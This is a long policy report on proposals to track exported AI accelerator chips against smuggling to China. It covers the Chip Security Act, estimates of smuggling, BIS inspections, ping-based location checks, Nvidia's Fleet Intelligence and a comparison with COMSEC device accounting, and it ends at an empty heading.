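BIS has no general register in which the owner of an AI accelerator could record a sale, a loss or a scrapped chip. Researchers have been designing one since 2023. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to set one up, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill. Some of its provisions resemble the rules that COMSEC custodians follow, but the people it covers have very different reasons from custodians for keeping accurate records.

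### The first registry proposals

Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking chips in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), as part of a scheme for checking that developers follow rules on training large AI models. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were working on, developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would compare the two. The scheme needs a record of who owns the chips because a developer could otherwise train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

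Fist and Grunewald proposed a registry with the narrower aim of catching smugglers. Their working paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. BIS would require exporters to report their shipments as a condition of a licence that it would normally grant. Any later resale, destruction or loss of a chip would also have to be reported.

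Every two weeks, BIS would pick chip IDs at random from the registry and tell the owners to send those chips to the nearest of about 30 US commercial offices around the world. Staff would check each chip's ID, look for signs of tampering and use the package receipt to confirm where the chip had come from, then return it within a day or two. The deadline for sending a chip would be short enough that an owner who had smuggled it into China would struggle to get it back in time. If a chip failed the inspection or never arrived, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, visit the owner's premises, or issue a temporary order to stop the owner from buying more.

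The number of inspections depends on the share of registered chips that are missing. If there are *S* chips in the registry, *N* of them have been smuggled and inspectors choose *n* at random, the chance that they miss all the smuggled ones is about (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of picking at least one, they need

*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

With 10,000 smuggled chips in a registry of one million, *n* is 229. CNAS wanted this level of confidence for every six-month period, so BIS would need about 460 inspections a year. If the registry grew to ten million chips and the number smuggled stayed the same, BIS would need about ten times as many inspections.

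This calculation covers only registered chips that their owners still claim to have. CNAS's steps for the program include no check on reports of destruction, so a smuggler could remove a chip from the sample by claiming to have scrapped it. Such claims would be easy to believe, because CNAS estimates that about 5% of accelerators in heavy use fail each year, or 50,000 in a registry of a million. If many of those were scrapped, 10,000 false reports spread over a year or two might not stand out. A registry could make false reports harder by asking owners to hand in their dead chips.

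CNAS also suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. But smugglers would have a reason to split their orders into batches of eight.

### What later designs changed

CNAS's registry starts when a chip leaves the United States, whereas the one Sastry and colleagues describe would start with the manufacturer. If a smuggler bought chips from an American reseller and exported them illegally, a registry of exports would have no entry for them, but one that started with the manufacturer would show who had bought them last.

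The registry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is meant to let governments check that others are keeping an agreement, whereas in CNAS's design only BIS has to read the registry. Under a treaty, each government would want evidence about the others' chips but would probably be reluctant to disclose the address of every large data center in its own country. One compromise would be to let inspectors see only the entries for the sites they were about to visit.

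The designs also draw on different precedents. Nuclear material accountancy, the usual comparison, is a natural model for a treaty because outside inspectors check a government's own records. CNAS's precedent is a rule that required exporters of certain high-performance computers to report on them after shipment, which is closer to the commercial chip trade. None of the designs appears to use the CCI system as a model, although its operators have the most experience tracking individual electronic devices from one holder to the next.

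### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the introduction of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton as the sponsor of the Senate version. Congress has revised the text several times. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed on June 28, would add a new version to the House's defense bill.

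This version covers AI chips, and computers that contain them, if US export rules control them and their makers designed or marketed them for data centers. It leaves out ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The requirements apply when someone exports a product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. They would therefore seem not to apply to a chip already in a foreign data center until someone re-exports or transfers it. The bill does not direct the Commerce Department to apply any of the requirements to chips in the United States, so it has the same gap as CNAS's registry.

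Commerce would have to make sure that each covered product has a "chip security mechanism", which can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The bill allows:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the products
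- periodic statements that all the products are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks in which a trusted server pings the chip
- any other method, or combination of methods, that gives Commerce significant confidence.

Commerce could accept a company's own statement only if the company certified that it had kept continuous and secure control of the products, including their repair and disposal. A COMSEC account has similar duties. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept an annual statement from a large American cloud provider but require location checks for a little-known reseller.

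| Time after the bill becomes law | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Commerce starts to assess the possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes proposed rules |
| 1 year | Commerce issues final rules and starts to require the mechanisms |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Commerce assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
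| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

If the bill became law in December 2026, chips might not need any mechanism until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates permitted, and Commerce could act sooner. The original bill gave Commerce only 180 days to introduce the first mechanisms, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise.

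The bill's duty to report possible diversion has weakened. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, the final rule had to make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a product had not been diverted. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" include this duty. The June text also ties the mechanisms to Commerce's recommendations, whereas the committee's version called for them "to the maximum extent practicable". Either change could allow a reluctant department to do less.

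If Commerce imposed the reporting duty, companies would have to report chips that stopped responding and any evidence of tampering, as well as known thefts, although they would first have a reasonable time to fix a faulty mechanism. COMSEC rules similarly require a custodian to report a missing device without waiting for proof of theft. But a power cut or network fault can also stop a chip from responding, so BIS could receive many reports about chips that had not moved.

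The bill allows Commerce to keep a registry of each exported product's location and current end user, but does not require it to. Commerce may also require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or shipping the products to supply this information. The bill does not specify an identifier or how often companies must update the record. Rehman argues that Congress should make the registry compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. Without a registry, Commerce could meet its obligations through thousands of separate audits and company statements but have no single list to check them against.

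Commerce could waive any of the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and went against national security interests. It would also have to show that its other export control powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a legislation-tracking page. Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reproduces a July report that a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill would include the chip bill. The House passed its own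 defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

Support grew in November after allegations about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

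The last important holdout was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the defense bill. The final text had not yet come out, but Faisal, citing Bloomberg, expected it within days. It could differ from Huizenga's June version on points such as the duty to report diversion. Both chambers would still have to pass the finished bill, and the president would have to sign it.

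### Arguments over mandatory tracking

Supporters mainly argue that export controls are of little use if nobody can tell where the chips go. FDD Action argues that the bill would strengthen the controls and make it harder for China to get advanced chips. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs the bill, said that every chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text would not require this, because Commerce could accept periodic inventories instead of any kind of tag.

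Supporters also expect tracking to help exporters. The findings in the original Senate bill predict that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries. Tracking could appeal to honest buyers in countries that Washington regards as smuggling risks, since they could prove that they still had their chips. The June text tells Commerce to recommend such changes but does not require it to relax any rule.

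The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a sponsor of the bill, replied that Nvidia's own staff had privately told him otherwise. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), he summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm his account or put anything in writing.

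The objection is strongest against large-scale ping-based checks. It is much weaker against inventories, since the armed forces have counted encryption devices by serial number for decades, though asking thousands of private companies in other countries to do the same would be new. The June text also limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, and does not direct it to require hardware changes for location checks.

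A company might also worry that inspections would interrupt its work. CNAS answers that data centers already replace failed chips all the time. Its program would remove one chip in 2,000 each year, or 0.05%, compared with an estimated failure rate of about 5%. That estimate is rough, because CNAS took Nvidia's specification for one chip model and assumed that chips in intensive use fail about five times as often.

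Privacy is a harder problem because a record of end users and locations would reveal how much computing power each company had and where it was. Competitors and foreign spies would like to know this. The bill applies the confidentiality rules of existing export law, which protect companies' information from public disclosure. Commerce would also have to explain how the rules would work in countries whose own laws restrict the transfer of data. These provisions would not prevent a leak or a hack. The NSA had a similar concern about listing all the Navy's COMSEC equipment in one database.

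Foreign customers may also suspect that a chip that reports its location to Americans could copy data for them or shut down on their command. If enough of these customers bought Chinese chips instead, the United States would lose sales and lose track of the hardware. Huizenga's text is meant to reassure them. It does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch", a block on use outside a permitted area, or anything that would meaningfully weaken the chip's security, but it does not forbid these features either. A buyer who distrusts American software may find an inventory easier to accept than a location ping, because a visitor can count the chips against a list of serial numbers without access to their software.

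The limits on remote control also have a drawback, because the bill would help investigators find diverted chips but would not stop anyone from using them.

### The two systems side by side

The table sets the CCI system beside CNAS's proposal and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act.

| | CCI | CNAS registry | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Mostly the US government; some contractors and allies | Chip buyers | Chip buyers |
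| Custodian | A named person appointed by the holder's organisation | The registered owner | No named person; Commerce decides which companies have duties |
| Office of record | The central office of each service or agency | BIS | Commerce, if it chooses to keep a record |
| Identifier | Serial number, or model and quantity for some items | Chip ID | Not specified |
| Inventory | Periodic count of every item, plus outside audits | Random samples every two weeks | Periodic audits or statements, location checks or other methods |
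| Loss report | Immediate, for any missing item | Required, with no stated deadline | Possibly required when a check fails, after time for repairs |
| Disposal | Authorised in advance; two people take part and sign | Owner reports it | No general procedure |
| Sanction | Removal from the post, military discipline or prosecution | Investigation and possibly a ban on further purchases | Penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |

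The biggest practical difference is in the custodian row. If an encryptor disappears, the Navy knows who signed the last receipt. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce demand information from almost everyone in the supply chain, but it would leave the department to decide who is responsible for a missing chip. The designer, the exporter, the reseller and the data center could each claim that someone else was responsible. Commerce could avoid this by naming one responsible company for each chip at every stage.

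The inventory row reflects a difference in purpose. A COMSEC custodian counts every item because even one missing device must be investigated. CNAS's samples are meant to detect smuggling on the scale of a large computing cluster, so they could miss a few hundred stolen chips and still serve that purpose.

### Custodians and owners

A Navy custodian looks after someone else's equipment. The owner appoints and pays the custodian, and can punish him or her if something is missing. The custodian gains nothing from a missing encryptor unless he or she stole it. Lost equipment usually means extra work and possible blame, which may tempt people to hide mistakes, as some did in Afghanistan. But the owner still wants to know what happened and can send auditors to find out.

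A company that buys AI accelerators normally owns them outright. If it sells them to a barred customer, it keeps the money, and it must also report the sale. At the $40,000 per chip that CNAS assumed in 2023, 1,000 accelerators would be worth $40 million before any smuggler's markup. The company's managers may tell the staff who do the inventory to lie on the owner's behalf, whereas a false inventory in a COMSEC account deceives the owner.

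This makes some of the CCI system's routine controls less useful. Two signatures on a form add little if both signatories work for a smuggler. An inventory on a known date is a good way to catch a careless custodian, but a dishonest owner could borrow chips for the day or show the inspector a different set of racks. Rehman therefore objects to the word "periodic" in the bill's description of audits and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The bill's text would not prevent Commerce from making audits unannounced, as some Army COMSEC audits are.

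An honest owner, such as a large cloud provider, has good reason to find out if an employee is stealing chips, so it would probably want accurate records. For such companies, a registry could work much as CCI accounting does, because the owner and the government would share the same aim. The bill partly recognises this by allowing reliable companies to vouch for their own products. BIS could then concentrate its inspectors on new resellers and companies with unclear ownership, where the CCI precedent is least reassuring.

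Contracts could also bring a buyer's interests closer to a custodian's. CNAS recommends that exporters require customers to get a BIS licence before reselling. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its tracking software. A supplier can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, which may deter a growing data-center company more than a fine would. The threat would not deter a shell company that planned to make one large purchase and disappear. Nvidia's motives are mixed, since it earns the same revenue from a chip whether or not the buyer diverts it.

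Leasing would go further. The United States keeps title to the COMSEC products it transfers to most countries, and a chip company could likewise keep title to its accelerators, lease them out, and demand them back at the end of the term. However, this would tie up much of the company's money, and a lessee intent on smuggling could still break the contract.

### Remote access

A company in China doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them over the internet, and neither an inventory nor a location check would reveal the customer. The US government has started to regulate such rentals directly. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November 2026 that a rule effective November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data center in Malaysia, for example, could break this rule even if its chips never moved.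 Congress was also considering restrictions on remote access in the AI Overwatch Act, another of the three chip bills that leaders had agreed to add to the defense bill.

The Chip Security Act deals mainly with the movement of hardware. Under the June text, Commerce would look in its first assessment for ways to detect whether someone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip. But the mechanisms it must then require only have to detect diversion to a destination of concern. The optional record would include each product's "current end-user", which could mean either the data center or the customer renting its chips. Commerce would have to define the term broadly for the record to help much with remote access.

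A registry designed to track hardware would have difficulty tracking who uses it. A chip may stay with one owner for years but serve several customers in a day, and a barred company could rent it through a foreign subsidiary or a middleman. Investigators would need contracts, payment records and proof of customers' identities. Cloud companies already hold some of these records, but many of their customers would object if the companies shared them with the US government.

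A custody record would still help investigators decide where to look. The November rule depends on whether a data center supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. If BIS trusts the registry, it can rule out a site with only a few dozen chips. For a site with 50,000 chips, BIS could ask for the customer list and compare the computing time sold with what the registered chips could provide. A large gap might mean that the operator had left out a customer or was using unregistered chips.

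## Field checks, tracking software and cost simulations for AI chips

The case for tracking AI chips after sale depends partly on how many are smuggled and how many existing checks catch. Nobody has counted either, but researchers have estimated smuggling from indictments, news reports and customs data, and government documents give a rough idea of how few inspections BIS can make. Practical experience with tracking software comes mostly from one product, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

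### Estimates of smuggling in 2024 and 2025

Tavenner does not name the source of the estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in those two years. It is probably Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, compares this figure with two earlier estimates, one by CNAS for 2024 and one by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who built on the CNAS estimate to cover 2025 as well.

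| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is in H100-equivalents, not chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one.

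Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips from both ends of the smuggling route. At the export end, it listed the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which covered about 157,000 chips. It then lowered the figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators knew of 100,000 diverted chips, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 125,000, and 10% would imply a million.

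For its estimate from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, compared with 530,000 from the export end.

The two results are fairly close, but they are not independent because they share some of the same cases. Epoch AI also took its ranges for sellers and sales largely from CNAS, and ChinaTalk built on CNAS as well, so the similarity of the three estimates in the table is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears.

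The underlying cases are firmer evidence, though courts had not tested most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Two cases account for more than four-fifths of the 157,000 chips. In the larger one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia products, which Epoch AI estimates at about 80,000 chips. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million worth of servers to China.

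The other case resembles a COMSEC inventory. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had found Megaspeed servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the sites it catalogued. Epoch AI lists the difference of 50,000 as possible diversion, but allows in its model that none were diverted. Allowing for zero seems sensible, given how many of the Navy's "lost" shipments had arrived.

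Customs records provide a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggled chips could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries classify or value the same goods. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government and corporate records and also found signs of transshipment through the region, as well as purchases by universities.

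There is therefore good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the figure of 450,000 is best treated as the middle of a very wide range. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

### BIS end-use checks

According to the Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG, 2026), BIS conducts two kinds of end-use checks on foreign buyers. It makes a pre-license check before it approves an export and a post-shipment verification after the goods arrive. A pre-license check may expose a shell company, but it cannot show whether the chips stayed where they were supposed to.

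According to the findings section of a House bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, there were more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. That is nearly 130 checks per officer per year, or more than two a week. Officers often cover several countries, and dozens of countries have no officer assigned.

These checks cover all kinds of goods that BIS controls, and the total includes pre-license checks, so the number of times an officer visited a data center to look for AI chips must be smaller, probably much smaller.

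OIG (2026) audited post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong and reported that they covered less than 1% of the items exported there each year. The small share would matter less if the inspections were a random sample of AI chips, but BIS has no general list to sample from. The audit also doesn't cover the countries where most chip smuggling would have to be detected. A chip smuggled to China should, on paper, be in a country such as Malaysia, so someone would have to notice its absence there.

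Mistakes can harm honest buyers. According to the same House bill, an inconclusive or failed check can lead BIS to deny a company export privileges or wrongly put it on a watch list.

BIS has grown, but mostly for other reasons. GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. About 60% of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS used it mainly to enforce controls on Russia and to set up an office for the security of technology supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. For fiscal 2026, BIS (2025) requested $239 million for its defense-related work, about twice the 2024 amount, partly for more enforcement at home and abroad.

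Nvidia also makes its own visits to customers' sites. It said in November 2026 that it would continue these post-shipment verifications, but did not say how many it makes or what it has found. A visit made for another purpose can miss smuggling. Epoch AI quotes a news report about a $120 million order from a Chinese appliance company, which was so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled.

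### Location from signal delay

A ping-based check could cover far more chips than 11 officers can visit. If a trusted server receives the chip's signed reply after time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct* / 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal has covered at most 3,000 km round trip, and the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so the chip can't be there.

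The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km. Light in an optical fibre travels at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. Cables also take indirect routes, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. But a cautious regulator would use the vacuum speed, because no network can exceed it.

A slow reply reveals little about where the chip is. If a reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, which would include Shenzhen, but a congested connection in Kuala Lumpur could cause the same delay. Operators would therefore need servers fairly near the chips, and would repeat the check and use the fastest reply. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Deliberately delaying a reply makes a chip appear farther away, so a smuggler gains nothing by it.

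CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from a Tech Times report. To show that a chip is within 20 miles using the speed of light alone, the server would have to receive its reply within about 0.2 milliseconds. That accuracy is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data center from its neighbour.

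The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says the method is much less precise than GPS but considers it harder to falsify. However, the method relies on the chip's key, which someone with access to the chip could extract. In case that happens, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. They correctly re-identified up to 100% of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests.

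IAPS also estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over a million chips, that would be less than a dollar per chip for the whole period, while the Navy's repair shops spent about $3.50 per item every year on counting. But the comparison favors the software system, because someone would still have to investigate chips that didn't respond to a ping, and because the Navy's figures come from actual labour while the IAPS figure is a forecast.

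The speed limit on signals is a law of physics, so it needs no field trial. A trial would be needed to measure how often chips that are in their declared locations would fail the check on ordinary commercial networks, but there appears to be no published record of a regulator trying it on a large number of exported chips. Industry groups urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to order a full review of technical feasibility before imposing any requirement, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They also opposed the mandate on grounds of cost, so a favourable review might not have satisfied them.

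### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence started as a tool for managing data centers. Nvidia described the service as optional when announcing it in December 2025, and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server.

The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service a stream of data on how heavily each GPU is working, its temperature and power use, and any faults in its memory or connections. It also reports which drivers and firmware the machine is running. Nvidia offers the service for free and has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects. The agent cannot change a server's settings.

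Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the service also checks that each supported GPU is genuine. The GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result using a certificate stored on the chip, and an Nvidia server compares the result with the expected values. This process, a form of attestation, could prevent many of the typing errors that caused problems for the Navy and the Army.

Attestation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Hoppers made up about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 and that Blackwells made up about half in 2025. Many of the chips already smuggled are therefore of a kind that Fleet Intelligence can list but not authenticate.

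Knowing that a chip is genuine does not show where it is. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains how operators group machines into "compute zones", which can represent data centers, states or countries. A new machine is listed as unassigned until the operator picks a zone. The zone is therefore the owner's declaration, much like the address in a self-reported registry. The operator can download the inventory as a spreadsheet, and the service keeps its data for a year by default.

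Nvidia may also use a stronger method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. Neither the user guide nor Nvidia's technical introduction describes such a check, and outsiders can't judge how accurate it would be without knowing how many servers there are and where they are located.

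Nvidia will require neoclouds (specialist GPU-rental companies) outside the United States to use software called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia has not given a start date or said which chips the requirement covers. It also hasn't explained what will happen to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will see the data outside an audit. It hasn't said how many GPUs it has sold, so nobody can work out what share the 100,000 represents. For comparison, Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000.

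The 100,000 figure is evidence that the software can run on many machines. It is weak evidence that the software can catch smugglers, because the service was optional when most of those GPUs were enrolled, and smugglers were unlikely to volunteer. A company could also enrol only some of its servers. Nvidia could look for gaps by comparing the enrolled chips with its sales records, but it has not said that it does. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

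Richard Rudometkin is the sales chief of a server company that partners with Nvidia and has a base in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would gladly install the required tool if doing so helped its customers get approval. He was more worried that BIS's new licence rules, which cover exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks.

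### The Georgetown study

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, is the fullest comparison of tracking methods. It assesses five categories of method against four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that a regulator can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to be useful, a dishonest owner would find it hard to cheat, and the regulator can repeat the check many times.

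| Method | How it locates a chip | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site | Meets all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends the chip to an inspector | Falls short on security |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chip on camera | Falls short on security |
| Inventory management tool | Software lists the chips an owner has | Falls short on security |
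| Geolocation: GPS | Satellite signals | Falls short on security |
| Geolocation: network topology | The networks the chip connects to | Falls short on security |
| Geolocation: ping | Signal delay to trusted servers | Meets all four criteria |

Some of the methods that fell short on security also failed on verifiability or accuracy. The assessment of mail-in inspections raises a problem for CNAS's registry, which relies on them for its random checks. CSET recommends that BIS begin by letting companies choose any method that meets all four criteria, which currently means pings or visits.

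These verdicts are expert judgements. The researchers also compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, they modelled how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

An example with invented numbers shows why pings have such an advantage. Suppose an inspector's visit costs $5,000 and covers 500 chips, or $10 per chip. A ping system that cost $1 million and covered 500,000 chips would cost $2 per chip and could check each chip many times. Even if it checked each chip only once, visits would be better value only if an inspector were more than five times as likely as the ping system to spot a diverted chip.

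Each of the ten million scenarios is a set of assumptions about costs and smuggling, not an observation, and the model calculates the consequences. Pings were at least as good in all of them, so the ranking doesn't depend on which assumptions are chosen from the ranges that CSET tested. But the result could still be wrong if every scenario shared a mistake, such as underestimating how many smugglers would learn to defeat the ping. Experience with a working system could eventually settle this, but only if there were an independent way to find the chips that the system missed.

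The simulation also can't estimate how much smuggling either method would prevent. Feldgoise expects location checks to give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but calls the size of any deterrent effect "unknowable". In its summary of the cost analysis, CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping system with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors could follow up on suspicious results, including chips that had stopped responding to pings.

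CSET's assessment of inventory management tools is the most relevant to the CCI precedent. A custodian who counts encryptors and reports their serial numbers does by hand what these tools do with software. In both cases the regulator depends on what the holder chooses to report, and BIS would often be relying on the company it had most reason to doubt. Fleet Intelligence appears to have the same weakness wherever it depends on zones that operators choose, though attestation makes it harder to report a chip that doesn't exist.

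The other half of COMSEC accounting is the outside audit, in which an auditor visits the account and counts the devices. CSET considers this kind of physical inspection sufficient on its own. The precedent therefore supports outside audits more strongly than it supports self-reported inventories, though the Chip Security Act would let Commerce accept either.

Inventories may still be a cheap source of the lists that inspectors need. The Army checks its COMSEC accounts roughly by combining self-reported inventories with occasional surprise visits. The simulation compared only pings and physical inspections, so it does not show whether that combination would be better value than either.

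## Whether serial-number accounting can cover millions of accelerators

The Army's combination of inventories and surprise visits covers far fewer items than a chip registry might have to. Storing records for tens of millions of chips would be easy. Keeping those records correct and checking them against the hardware would be feasible but take much more work. Any estimate of that work depends on assumptions about error rates, counting times and data center sizes, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

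### How many items there are

The Navy had about 440,000 COMSEC items in its inventory in 2010, which gives a rough idea of the older system's scale. That figure covers only one service and may include items other than CCIs. If the other services and agencies together held four times as many, which is only a guess, the government would have had about 2.2 million items.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips worldwide by the last quarter of 2025, counted as physical chips, not H100-equivalents. Nvidia sold about half of them. Google and Amazon supplied most of the rest, and Epoch AI notes that they build their chips mainly to use themselves and to rent out through their cloud services, so those chips should seldom change hands.

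Nobody seems to know how many of the 20 million are installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready for installation, some of which may still be in warehouses, and does not subtract retired chips. Most of its estimates could also be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records one large correction in March 2026, when new information from Amazon lowered the estimate for its Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, a difference of two and a half times the Navy's whole inventory.

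The total has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's published quarterly figures add up to at least eight million chips of all makes for 2025. If sales in 2026 only match that, the worldwide total will be about 28 million by the end of the year.

A registry of exports would be much smaller. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If chips are distributed in the same proportions as computing power, about 18% of the 20 million, or 3.6 million, are in other countries.

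| Population | Number | Date | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy COMSEC items | 440,000 | 2010 | One service; may include items other than CCIs |
| Defense Department item registry | 16 million | 2011–12 | Assumes no item was registered twice |
| AI accelerators shipped worldwide | 20 million | End of 2025 | Includes retired and uninstalled chips |
| AI accelerators outside the US and China | 3.6 million | End of 2025 | Assumes chips are spread like computing power |

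Accelerators therefore far outnumber the items the Navy has counted, but the Defense Department has another registry of about the right size.

### The Defense Department's item registry

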